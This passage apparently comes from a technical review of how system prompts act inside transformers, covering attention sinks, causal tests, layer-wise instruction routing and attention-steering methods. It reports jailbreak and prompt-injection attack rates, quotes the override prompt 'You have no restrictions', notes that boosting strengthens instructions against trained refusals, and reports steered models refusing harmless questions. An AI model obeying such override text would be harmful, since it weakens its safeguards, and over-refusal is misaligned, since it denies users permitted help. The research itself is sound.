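They also reason that if a sink only absorbed attention, the head's output would be shortest when the sink took all of it. They found that the output was shortest when the sink took less than that. For example, suppose the sink's vector has length 0.3, the other tokens' weighted average has length 1, and the cosine between them is −0.2. The output is then shortest, at about 0.27, when the sink takes 88% of the attention, and it grows to 0.30 when the sink takes all of it. But a sink vector at right angles to the other tokens' average would also put the minimum below 100%, at about 92%, so this is weaker evidence than the negative cosines and the shrinking experiment.

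Even the shrinking experiment shows only that sinks do something, not what they do. It altered the first token in 29 layers at once, and a model trained with a small constant vector in all those places might do worse without it whether or not that vector suppresses anything.

Both accounts may be right about different heads. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink with the same attention pattern in transformers that process images. Some sinks had very short value vectors, and setting these to zero made almost no difference. Others had value vectors of normal length and added a shared vector to many positions, and removing that contribution changed the model's internal representations. Language models may differ because their tokens cannot attend to later ones.

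*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) provides some related evidence from language models. It describes a classifier trained to detect false answers from the strength of a model's sinks. The classifier relied mostly on sinks with long value vectors, but the paper does not claim that these sinks cause the errors.

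### What heavy attention to a system prompt shows

A chart of attention weights will usually show a bright stripe at the start of the context. Much of this stripe is the attention sink, so it does not by itself show that the model is focusing on its instructions. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token received 70.8% of the attention on average but made 14.2% of the contribution. In the 1-billion-parameter model the gap was smaller, 63.2% against 24.3%. Their table prints identical figures for the 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, so one row may be a copying error, though the text repeats the numbers for the 8-billion-parameter model.

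The measured attention to a system prompt can depend heavily on whether the analyst counts the first token as part of the prompt. Suppose the first token is a start marker that takes 70.8% of the attention, and Malthaner's directive gets 13.8% of the rest, which is its share when it has a logit advantage of 3 over 1,000 other tokens. The directive then gets 4% of the total attention, but an analyst who counts the marker as part of the prompt will report 75%.

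*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) notes that if a model uses no start marker, the sink falls on whatever token comes first, which could be a role tag or the first word of the directive. "Guard" would attract a great deal of attention in that position, but so would any other word. The rescaling that Sun and colleagues describe would also remove most of the difference between one first word and another in the middle layers. Later words do not have this problem, but the first position is a poor place for a word whose meaning matters, even though it is the most powerful position according to the argument for a short opening directive.

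Leaving the first token out of the count helps, but it isn't enough, because sinks can also form later. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) shows an example from LLaMA2-7B-Chat in which the 11th token is also a sink, with short key and value vectors. Sun and colleagues report that full stops and line breaks often become sinks, so even a prompt as short as "Guard growth and ease pain." could contain one at its full stop.

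Binkowski and colleagues found that the strongest sink almost always lies in the prompt, typically on the start marker. They point out that this sink doesn't ensure that the model uses the rest of the prompt, and that it isn't consistently associated with fewer false answers. High attention at the start is therefore not evidence that the model is following the prompt. A directive with long, well-aligned value vectors can also have a large effect from a small share of attention, as token B did in the example, so low attention is not evidence that the model is ignoring the directive.

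### The dispute over attention as explanation

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained models to classify film reviews, news stories and medical records. Most were recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, removing the words with the most weight should change the prediction most, and shifting the weights to other words should change it too.

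A word's attention weight did not consistently match its influence on the output, and changing the weights did not consistently change the output. On film reviews, the rank correlation between a word's attention weight and the effect of deleting it was only about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same order. Researchers also kept the trained network fixed and searched for very different weights that gave the same output. For one negative review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste" and the substitutes on "was", but the prediction stayed at 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). Attention did matter in some cases, such as when a hospital record showed that a patient had diabetes. A few words carried the evidence there, and moving attention off them changed the result.

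Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that the substitute weights came from a search, not from a trained model. A network learns its attention together with everything else, so swapping the weights by hand breaks the connection being tested. They added that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

Their experiments supported part of this. On one news dataset, a model forced to attend equally to every word scored 0.960, against 0.964 with normal attention, so shuffling the weights on that dataset could not prove anything. They also gave the trained weights to a simpler model that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with those weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to make similar predictions using different attention. The trained weights evidently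 contained information about which words matter.

Although Wiegreffe and Pinter disputed Jain and Wallace's conclusion, they accepted the evidence that attention weights correlate only weakly with the effect of deleting words. They also confirmed that whole models can learn to attend differently and still make similar predictions, but the differences in attention were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. They defended attention as a plausible account of a prediction. The claim that a directive controls a model is about cause and effect, and neither paper supports basing it on attention weights alone.

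Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, studied this question in transformers. They measured the length of each weighted value vector in BERT, a model that reads text in both directions, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had found that BERT attends heavily to punctuation and to the marker that separates two passages. For the separator, the attention weight and the length of the value vector before weighting had a correlation of −0.69, so they largely cancelled out and the marker contributed little. For ordinary words, the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). BERT also gave common words shorter value vectors, but their attention weights showed no such pattern. Contribution weights also account for the direction of the vectors.

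Attention weights can still help to estimate influence if someone first calibrates them against a causal test. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, note that averaging the weights over all heads is unreliable. They removed tokens, recorded the effects, and used those effects to learn how much each head's weights should count. The resulting estimates were about as good as those from methods that remove tokens many times, and required much less computation.

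### Tests that establish influence

The most direct test of influence is the deletion test that Ferrando and colleagues describe. It captures a directive's effects through every route, and a developer can run it without access to the model's internals. But deleting the directive also shortens the context and shifts all the text after it, and if the directive came first, deleting it moves the attention sink too. Replacing the directive with a neutral sentence of the same length avoids most of these side effects.

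If a model replies differently when the directive is present, the directive influenced it, but the model didn't necessarily follow the directive. For example, adding "Answer only in French" might make the model's replies more formal but leave them in English.

Blocking attention is more selective because a researcher can choose which heads, layers and later positions to block. Setting the directive's attention logits to minus infinity there makes its weights zero. Within a layer, the other tokens' weights then grow in equal proportion, which is the prefix identity in reverse. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) relies on the premise that if an image region strongly influences a passage of a model's answer, blocking attention to that region should change the passage substantially. If blocking attention to a directive in a single layer changes nothing, that is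 only weak evidence that the directive lacks influence, because earlier layers may already have copied its information to other tokens.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone set the value vectors to zero, which removes what the tokens supply but leaves the attention weights in that layer unchanged. For sinks, zeroing the values and blocking attention can give opposite results. In the image models that Fesser and colleagues studied, zeroing the short value vectors of passive sinks changed little, but blocking attention to the same sinks was disruptive because softmax shifted that attention to tokens with real content. A researcher who only blocked attention could mistake a passive sink for an important source of information.

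Switching off a whole head also complicates these experiments because it changes the inputs to every later layer, and therefore the attention weights there. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a way to separate this side effect from the head's own effect. The researcher records all the attention weights during a normal run, then runs the model again with the head switched off and the recorded weights held in place. In that paper, the results were similar whether or not the weights were held in place, but they might not be for a system prompt.

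The third method is to replace activations, the vectors that a model computes as it runs. A researcher runs the helicopter question once under the pirate prompt and once under a plain prompt of the same length, then copies selected vectors from the first run into the second. If the reply turns into pirate dialect, those vectors carried the instruction. Because they come from a normal run, they are less likely than zeros to put the model in a state that never occurs in practice. The researcher can also try different layers and positions to locate the instruction's effect. Attention steering, which raises or lowers the attention on chosen tokens while the model runs, is also a causal test.

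## How an instruction acts through the layers

An instruction can shape a reply without receiving direct attention at every layer. Once some heads have copied information from the instruction into later positions, the model can use the copies. In several experiments, blocking attention to the instruction after the middle layers made little difference.

### Direct and relayed routes

When a chat begins, the model computes keys and values for the system prompt's tokens in every layer, and the software stores them for reuse. Ordinary attention can therefore use the instruction in every layer, but an attention head draws much information from it only if the head's query matches the instruction's keys.

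Information from an instruction can also reach the last position indirectly. Suppose a model has two layers, and its context holds an instruction followed by a user's question. In the first layer, a head copies information from the instruction into the question's vectors. In the second layer, a head at the last position attends to the question and retrieves that information. The second head's output therefore depends on the instruction, even though the head may give the instruction itself almost no weight. A model with 32 layers has room for many such indirect paths.

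The reply itself can also carry an instruction's effect forward. Under the instruction "Answer only in French", the first few French words make more French likely even if no head attends to the instruction again. *CASE* (2026) proves a related point about models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Even if a researcher blocks attention from the answer to the instruction in every layer and head, the instruction can still affect the answer through the reasoning tokens. The attention share leaves out these indirect effects because it counts only the weights on the prompt's own tokens.

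### Blocking attention layer by layer

In *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) looked for the layer at which a model no longer needs to read its instructions. They asked four models to translate between English and French, with example translations in the context and, in some runs, a written instruction. They blocked all attention to the examples and any instruction from a chosen layer upwards, but left the sentence to be translated visible. They repeated the test, starting the block one layer higher each time.

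When the block started in the early layers, translation failed almost completely. In the middle layers, starting it a little higher could raise the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100, by more than 20 points. In two LLaMA models with 32 layers, the score then leveled off around layer 18 for translation into French and layer 14 for translation into English. The models still needed attention to the source sentence well above those layers, but they had already encoded the task.

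Translation suits this pattern because the model has to identify one task and then carry it out. Other tasks may need attention in more of the layers. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) reports that models could often do without attention in their top layers on three of four datasets, but their accuracy on mathematics exercises fell to chance without it. A model following a detailed rule book might likewise need to attend to particular clauses again in later layers, whereas "Answer only in French" is closer to translation.

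*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces how a few trigger tokens make a model change language. Erasing the tokens' stored keys and values in different layers showed that layers 0 and 17 mattered most. By layer 17, attention had moved the trigger's information into the residual stream at later positions.

There is less evidence on system prompts themselves. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) blocked attention from the final position to the system instructions, five layers at a time. One model depended strongly on these instructions, but only over a range of intermediate layers. This was a single selected case, and the paper warns that such effects vary with the prompt and the choice of layers.

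An instruction's position also determines which relays are possible. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Anchor*, gave models an image and a text that supported different answers, plus an instruction to use one of them. Blocking the reply's attention to the image and text had little effect, but blocking the instruction's attention to them had a large effect, as did blocking the reply's attention to the instruction in the deeper layers. The models had collected information from the image and text at the instruction's tokens and largely made the choice between them there.

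This kind of processing requires the instruction to come after the evidence, which puts a system prompt at the start of the context at a disadvantage. Its tokens cannot attend to the user's message, so the model has to combine the instruction and the message at the user's tokens or in the reply.

### The heads that carry instructions

An instruction also acts through some attention heads more than others. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). With the model's weights fixed, it adjusts the gates so that the model predicts correct answers as well as possible. It then refits them twice, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once with a slight pressure towards 0. A head helps with the task if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and interferes if its gate stays closed under pressure to open.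 If the gate follows the pressure both times, the head is irrelevant to the task.

In Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, about a quarter of the attention heads helped with questions about syntax or common sense, and nearly two thirds were irrelevant. Just over half helped with mathematics. The helpful set often changed when Nam and colleagues repeated the fitting from a different random start, so a model seems to have several combinations of heads that can perform the same task.

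To isolate the attention heads that carry instructions, researchers gave a model six simple word tasks, such as forming plurals. They posed each task in two ways, either with a written instruction and one example or with ten examples and no instruction. Using five of the tasks, they fitted gates to the heads so that the model failed with the instruction but still performed well with the examples, then tested the gates on the sixth. When the sixth task was forming plurals, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% with the instruction but only to 92% with the examples. The model could still form plurals, but it could no longer get the task from the instruction. The separation was less clean on some other tasks, which suggests that some heads serve both purposes.

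Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, searched for attention heads that respond to instructions. They gave a model an uninformative prompt and replaced one head's output with its average output under a real instruction. If this made the correct answer more likely, that head carried information about the task. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 4 of the 20 most important heads for instructions were also among the 20 most important when the prompt showed the task through examples.

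The most important heads were nearly the same for instructions of at most 16 tokens and for longer ones. Short instructions therefore don't appear to work through a separate mechanism, at least on simple tasks like naming a country's capital. These results are also a reason not to average the attention share over all heads, since the average mixes the heads that carry the instruction with many that don't.

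### Which prompts change which layers

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, measured how much 20 short system prompts changed the internal state of 17 models. They ran the same 100 questions with and without each prompt and compared the activations in every layer on a similarity scale where 1 means identical structure. They counted a layer as changed if the similarity fell below 0.95.

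In the 14 smaller models, prompts that assigned a persona reorganised 50% of the layers on average, and prompts about format reorganised 45%. The figure was 26% for prompts that set a subject area, 7% for safety instructions, and about 5% for minimal prompts, which added almost nothing to the baseline. Length didn't explain the difference, since the safety prompts averaged 15 tokens and the personas 14. A simple classifier could tell from the activations which kind of prompt was present with at least 85% accuracy in every layer, including those the prompt hadn't reorganised.

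Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply, and that this helps explain why users can get around them. Their experiment doesn't establish this. Its questions covered factual recall, reasoning and creative writing, where a safety instruction has little to change, whereas a Shakespearean persona affects every sentence. The instruction "You have no restrictions" changed almost the same layers as the safety prompts, as one would expect if neither was very relevant to the questions. A small change can also be decisive if it is in the right direction. Repeating the measurement on dangerous requests would be a better test.

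### Giving the system prompt its own route

If attending to the system prompt at more layers gives more control, adding layers that attend only to it should help. Li (2026) tried this in *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers* by inserting new blocks into a frozen model. Each block computes queries from every position but takes keys and values only from the system prompt. It adds the result to the residual stream and then applies a feed-forward step. The blocks initially leave the stream unchanged, and training on 50,000 general examples determines what they add.

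Inside such a block, the softmax covers only the system prompt, so the prompt's attention share is 1 for every later token, however long the conversation becomes. In ordinary heads, the conversation dilutes that share. The model's ordinary attention still covers everything, including hostile text.

Li compared ten placements in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 28 layers:

| Placement | Number of blocks |
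|---|---|
| After every layer | 28 |
| After every other layer | 14 |
| Layers 1–11 | 11 |
| Layers 9–19 | 11 |
| Layers 18–28 | 11 |
| Last half, contiguous | 15 |
| Last half, interleaved | 8 |
| Last quarter | 8 |
| Last eighth | 5 |
| After the final layer only | 1 |

A few blocks spread over the late layers generally gave the best results for the number of parameters added, though no placement was best in every case. A single block at the end was usually a worse choice. Early or dense placements did badly on several tests of instruction-following and security.

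Li then added five late blocks to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and trained two other versions on the same data with nearly the same number of new parameters. One used LoRA throughout the network. The other had extra feed-forward blocks in the same late positions, with no special access to the system prompt. The scores are percentages. The last three tests report attack success rates, so lower is better.

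| Test | Unmodified | LoRA | Extra feed-forward | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.25 | 64.88 | 68.01 | 68.25 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.37 | 76.95 | 83.02 | 83.02 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 71.16 | 57.12 | 61.74 | 69.13 |
| Long-IFEval (the same, with long padding) | 41.40 | 34.66 | 31.84 | 33.92 |
| SysBench (obeying system messages) | 60.76 | 45.82 | 42.32 | 58.60 |
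| SQuAD (questions about a text) | 47.50 | 64.55 | 59.33 | 58.75 |
| Glaive (calling software functions) | 14.78 | 21.87 | 1.89 | 6.66 |
| IH-Challenge (instruction hierarchy) | 11.13 | 20.79 | 12.01 | 14.14 |
| InjecAgent (injection through tools) | 82.00 | 84.75 | 71.55 | 81.90 |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 10.00 | 73.61 | 38.05 | 25.00 |
| TensorTrust (prompt injection) | 7.83 | 5.05 | 7.22 | 6.80 |

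Compared with the extra feed-forward blocks, the dedicated cross-attention route raised scores by 16 points on SysBench and 7 on IFEval. It also reduced the success of many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills the context with examples of harmful compliance. But the unmodified model beat the cross-attention version on six of the eleven tests and tied on one. The unmodified model followed system messages slightly more often, and many-shot jailbreaking succeeded against it 10% of the time, compared with 25% for the cross-attention version. On Long-IFEval, where thousands of tokens of essays follow the instruction in the system prompt, the unmodified model scored 41% and the cross-attention version 34%.

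Much of the damage probably came from the training data, since both comparison versions also got worse at following instructions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a dedicated route is harmful. Still, five blocks that attended only to the system prompt were not enough to make the model more obedient than the original. Li trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

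### Why late and sparse placement did better

The model's structure suggests some reasons why placement mattered, though Li doesn't test them. An early block changes the input to nearly all the frozen layers above it, which were trained on different inputs. A late block affects fewer layers. It also works with vectors that already reflect what the user is asking, so its queries can pick out the relevant part of the prompt.

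Using more blocks disturbs the model at more points and adds parameters. Each block in the smaller model has about 38 million parameters, so 28 blocks have more than a billion, roughly two thirds as many as the model itself. Fifty thousand examples may be too few to train them well. But if there is only one block and it comes after the final layer, no later layers can process what it adds.

Despite an apparent conflict, late placement could be compatible with the finding by Sia and colleagues that models have usually read their instructions by the middle layers. Ordinary heads may already do the early reading, so that an extra early route duplicates their work while a late one supplies the instruction again. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

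The size of a block's contribution didn't predict how well a placement worked. Li measured this size by dividing the average length of the vector each block added by the average length of the block's input. Dense early placements made large initial changes but scored badly, and the single final block made a large change without giving the best results. The good late placements made moderate changes, some only a little above 1% of the input's length.

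Length doesn't measure direction, as with value vectors, so a large addition may push the model towards the wrong output, and a small one may be enough to change the output when two options are close. The measure also includes the block's feed-forward step, which can learn tendencies from the training data that are unrelated to the prompt. The extra feed-forward blocks had no dedicated route to the prompt but showed a similar pattern of changes in the late layers.

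### Models that do not read the whole context at every layer

Many recent models do not use full attention in every layer. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) lists the designs of several. Qwen3.5-4B has three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer. Gemma-4-E4B has five sliding-window layers for each global one. Nemotron 3 Nano 4B combines attention with Mamba layers, which carry a running summary of the text instead of attending to every earlier token.

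A sliding-window layer attends only to the most recent tokens. If the window covers 1,000 tokens and the instruction is 10,000 tokens back, the instruction's attention weight in that layer is zero, however well its keys match the query. In a model like Gemma-4-E4B, only one layer in six could attend to it directly. The other layers can still use information from the instruction that a global layer has copied to nearby tokens, or that sliding-window layers have passed forward one window at a time.

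Linear attention has no such cutoff, but it doesn't keep a separate key and value for each token. In its simplest form, a head keeps one table of numbers, S, and updates it at every position:

S(i) = S(i − 1) + v(i) k(i)ᵀ, and o(i) = S(i) q(i)

The term v(i) k(i)ᵀ is a grid of the products of each entry in the value vector with each entry in the key vector. The table stays the same size however long the text becomes, so the instruction shares it with everything that follows. Qwen3.5-4B uses a variant called Gated DeltaNet, which can also fade or overwrite old contents. If a gate kept 99% of the table at each step, only 0.004% of the instruction's original entry would remain after 1,000 tokens. If it kept 99.99%, about 90% would remain. Training determines how the gates respond to the text, so a model can learn to preserve an instruction, but putting the instruction first doesn't guarantee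 that it will be preserved.

In a long context, not every layer of these models attends to the instruction, and the linear layers have no softmax weights to compare. System prompts still work in these models. In short contexts, Lowet and Kurzeja found that a safety prompt protected Qwen3.5-4B from several jailbreaks about as well as their trained constitutional adapters did. Evidently, not every layer needs to attend directly to an instruction, but these designs depend more on the few layers that still can, and on the copies of the instruction those layers make.

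### Replacing a prompt with vectors

If a prompt acts by changing the residual stream, making the same changes directly should have the same effect. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) tested this in *Steer Like the LLM*. They generated a reply under a prompt asking for a trait, such as flattering the user, and then ran the same reply through the model without that prompt. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get the prompt's effect on every token in every layer.

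The effect was strongest at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could turn towards or away from the trait. In some layers the prompt added almost nothing new except at the first few tokens of the question, and these layers alternated with others where it acted more broadly. Some layers therefore make little use of the prompt, even in models that can attend to it at every layer.

Heyman and Vandeputte then trained a substitute, which they call Prompt Steering Replacement. Where h(i) is the activation at position i, the substitute adds

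α · max(0, w · h(i) + b) · z

The vector z gives the direction of the trait, and α sets the overall strength. The learned vector w and number b determine how much of a push each token receives, so some tokens get a strong one and others get none. The best version applied the push in all layers, with separate learned values for each.

At equal coherence of the replies, the substitute expressed three personality traits slightly more strongly than the prompt did in two Llama models (92.5 against 91.5, and 96.4 against 95.7, out of 100) and much more strongly in Qwen2.5-7B (83.9 against 71.6). A version of the substitute that acted in only one layer scored between 61 and 75. The substitute had the advantage of training examples from cases where the prompt had worked, but it needed no prompt in the context at run time.

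Replacing the prompt with a learned direction worked less well for exact instructions about format. In Gemma-2-9B, accuracy was 85.7% with the prompt and 71.9% with the best substitute. Some of these instructions contain a detail, such as the number of sections to include, that the written tokens carry but a single learned direction cannot represent. A flattering manner may vary only in strength, whereas "include two sections" and "include three sections" require different behaviour.

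A brief intervention can also have a lasting effect. Zhu and Zhu added a vector at only the last token of the input, or over five tokens starting there, and then let the model continue normally. In one example, changing a single token's activation made a model begin its reply to a dangerous request with "Sorry" and go on to refuse. In other tests, a brief early intervention affected the format of a final answer that came after long reasoning. The experiments don't show whether the altered activations or the words already generated sustained the effect.

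An ordinary transformer still needs attention to use a written prompt, because no other component moves information between positions. These substitutes show that a developer who can edit activations can produce much of a prompt's effect without a written directive. Both methods affect the reply by changing the residual stream, so a short directive has an advantage over a longer text only if it produces a more useful change.

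## What happens when attention to an instruction is raised

If attention to an instruction makes a model follow it, raising that attention should increase compliance. Attention steering tests this directly by changing only the attention logits while the model runs, leaving the prompt and weights unchanged. In most published experiments compliance did rise, but when the boost was too strong, the models followed the instruction and neglected the question.

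### Three rules for adding attention

Adding a constant c to a token's logit multiplies its exponentiated logit by exp(c). If an instruction holds a share λ of a head's attention, the boost changes its share to

λ′ = λ·exp(c) / (λ·exp(c) + 1 − λ)

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) expresses three steering methods in terms of such constants.

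PASTA (Post-hoc Attention Steering) lowers the attention logits of other tokens instead of raising those of the instruction. In selected heads, it adds log α to the logit of every token outside the instruction. α is usually 0.01, which reduces those tokens' exponentiated logits to a hundredth of their original values. To choose the heads, a developer steers them one at a time on sample tasks and keeps those that help, which is slow in a model with a thousand heads.

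SpotLight needs no such search because it covers every head in every layer. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, set a target share for the instruction. Wherever the current share is below the target, SpotLight adds log(target share / current share) to the logits of the instruction's tokens. Heads that already meet the target stay as they are. The result falls slightly short of the target because softmax rescales the weights afterwards:

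new share = target / (1 + target − current)

With a target of 0.1 and a current share of 0.02, the new share is 0.093.

InstABoost, the method that Guardieiro and colleagues propose, adds the same constant B to the instruction's logits in all heads and layers. They express its strength as M = exp(B) and tried values of M up to 20. The three rules treat the same head very differently:

| Share before steering | PASTA, α = 0.01 (selected heads) | SpotLight, target 0.1 | InstABoost, M = 10 |
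|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33.4% | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 84.0% | 9.5% | 34.5% |
| 30% | 97.7% | 30.0% | 81.1% |

SpotLight raises every head's attention to the instruction to a similar level, including heads that have nothing to do with instructions, such as the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B. InstABoost adds much more attention where the instruction already had some than where it had almost none.

InstABoost's strongest setting would raise the share of attention on Malthaner's eight-token directive, which has a logit advantage of 3, from 13.8% to 76% among 1,000 other tokens, but only from 0.16% to 3.1% among 100,000.

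### Gains on checkable instructions

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight with a target of 0.1 on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Their main benchmark was IFEval, a set of 541 prompts. Each prompt contains one to three instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which a model followed every instruction.

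| Model | No steering | PASTA | SpotLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 42 | 42 | 53 |
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 32 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47 | 50 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 44 | 51 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 41 | 42 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45 | 45 | 54 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49 | 52 | 55 |

SpotLight helped every model, by 7.7 percentage points on average. The average relative improvement over the seven models was 18%. The paper gives it as 26%, which is the figure for Qwen2.5 3B, the model that gained most. When each prompt contained ten instructions, the models followed all of them in 10% to 21% of cases without steering and in 13% to 28% with it, so even the best steered model broke at least one instruction in nearly three quarters of prompts.

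These instructions came after the user's question, not in a system prompt at the start. A multi-turn version was closer to the situation of a system prompt, since five instructions stood at the beginning and had to hold for five user requests. Accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% over the conversation without steering and by 9.3% with SpotLight. In Granite 3.1 8B the drop shrank from 22.1% to 6.3%. Repeating the instructions at every turn, which needs no access to the model's internals, also helped a great deal: the unsteered model's accuracy then fell by only about 5%. (Split-softmax, another steering method, targets the same decline.)

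SpotLight's effect also depended on the type of instruction. On ComplexBench, which mixes several kinds of constraint, it helped most with structure, such as output formats and punctuation. It did not improve results on constraints such as being helpful or supportive. Venkateswaran and Contractor think performance on these may depend more on what the model can already do. "Ease pain" resembles these constraints more than it resembles a formatting rule.

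One experiment offers some support for the idea that an instruction should receive attention at every layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering a single head, or all the heads in a single layer, often gave worse results than no steering. Steering one head in each layer gave better results than no steering, and steering all the heads gave the best results.

### InstABoost on 15 tasks

Guardieiro and colleagues tested short instructions placed directly before a question, mainly in Llama 3 8B. Six tasks asked for an emotion, such as sadness. Four tasks asked the model to answer as if it sought power or wealth, two concerned factual questions, and one asked for a non-toxic continuation of a sentence. The figures below are success rates in percent.

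| Type of task | No instruction | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 4.3 | 69.3 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Power or wealth | 16.0 | 86.0 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| Factual questions | 59.0 | 62.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Non-toxic continuation | 5.0 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |

In the other two tasks, the instruction conflicted with the model's trained refusals. InstABoost strengthened the instruction's effect there too, so a boost works whether the instruction is good or bad.

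Writing the instruction produced most of the effect. Raising attention to it with InstABoost added another 19 points on the emotion tasks and 6.5 on the power and wealth tasks, but nothing on factual questions. One of the factual tasks instructed the model to answer with the correct fact, and paying more attention to that instruction doesn't help a model that doesn't know the fact. The two-point loss on non-toxic continuations is well within the margin of error.

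Results also varied between models. In Gemma 7B, InstABoost raised the success rate on open questions about wealth from 38% to 84%, but the rate on the matching questions about power fell from 36% to 34%.

The comparison with the other methods slightly favours InstABoost. The researchers tuned the strengths of InstABoost and SpotLight on held-out examples, but ran PASTA at one fixed strength. Their rule for selecting PASTA's attention heads drew on the top 700 for each task, whereas Venkateswaran and Contractor had used 75.

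### Obeying the instruction and ignoring the question

Raising attention to an instruction lowers attention to the user's question. If a boost raises the instruction's share of a head's attention from 30% to 81%, the weight on every other token falls to 27% of what it was.

To measure the damage to the replies, Guardieiro and colleagues had another language model rate each one from 0 to 2 for fluency and for relevance, meaning whether it tried to answer the question. Average fluency across the six emotions was 1.76 with the instruction alone, 1.81 with PASTA, 1.74 with InstABoost and 1.42 with SpotLight. It was 1.20 with DiffMean, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state and doesn't change attention directly.

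Relevance fell steeply as SpotLight's target rose. When asked to define art while feeling sad, the model gave a mournful definition at a target of 0.2 and scored 2 for relevance. At 0.4 it replied, "I am feeling a deep sense of sadness as I respond", and never mentioned art. InstABoost still scored 2 for relevance on this question with M = 19, although its fluency score dropped from 2 to 1.

InstABoost can also fail this way. One of the paper's sample questions asks for the world's longest river. With the sadness instruction alone, the model's reply included a sigh and named the Nile. With InstABoost, the part of the reply printed in the paper mentions lost things and the tears of the past but doesn't name a river.

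Over-focus also affects safety instructions. Venkateswaran and Contractor wrote system prompts that told models to refuse questions on certain harmful topics, then added harmless questions with alarming wording, such as how to "kidnap" an audience's attention. Raising SpotLight's target made models refuse more of both the harmful requests and the harmless ones. Under PASTA, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless question. *The Safety Operator* (2026) points out that attention boosting cannot correct these false refusals, because it can strengthen an instruction but never weaken it below its normal effect.

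An outside test shows the trade-off most clearly. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*, tested the earlier methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using IFEval and school mathematics problems that required a particular answer format. For the mathematics problems, they scored the format and the answer separately.

| Method | IFEval: all instructions followed | Maths: format correct | Maths: answer correct |
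|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 73.5% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Instruction between asterisks | 75.3% | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| Examples in the prompt | 74.8% | 98.9% | 87.1% |
| PASTA, α = 0.01 | 66.7% | 99.2% | 48.1% |
| PASTA, α = 0.1 | 76.5% | 98.9% | 62.7% |
| SpotLight, target 0.3 | 59.7% | 98.8% | 38.0% |
| SpotLight, target 0.1 | 76.3% | 95.4% | 78.7% |
| Directer | 78.8% | 99.1% | 86.9% |

With a target of 0.3, SpotLight got the format right almost every time but more than halved the number of correct answers. Kang and Kim treat 0.3 as SpotLight's official setting, but Venkateswaran and Contractor used 0.1 throughout, and at 0.1 accuracy fell by only four points. The gain on IFEval was 2.8 points, much smaller than the 9 points Venkateswaran and Contractor reported for the same model. Their unsteered model scored only 42%, compared with 73.5% in Kang and Kim's test. Both teams used a language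 model to rewrite the prompts, separating the instructions from the task, and differences in the rewriting may explain part of the gap.

Kang and Kim's own method, Directer, multiplies the keys of the instruction's tokens by 100, then limits how far this can change the output. At each step, it compares the steered model's most likely next token with the unsteered model's. It accepts the steered token only if the unsteered model gave it at least half the probability of its own most likely token. Otherwise it steers half as many layers and tries again, using the unsteered output if no attempt passes. When the number of steered layers was fixed, steering a few helped slightly and steering more made performance fall steeply, unlike in SpotLight, whose boost is much gentler.

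Changing only the text of the prompt achieved much of the same effect. Putting asterisks around the instruction raised the IFEval score by 1.8 points, and including examples in the prompt matched Directer on the mathematics test.

Kang and Kim also boosted attention to randomly chosen prompt tokens instead of the instruction. This raised accuracy on IFEval, averaged over two scoring methods, from 77.5% to 79.2%, while boosting the instruction raised it to 81.8%. Most of the gain therefore depended on which tokens they boosted, but about two fifths of it may not have.

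### A theory of competing rules

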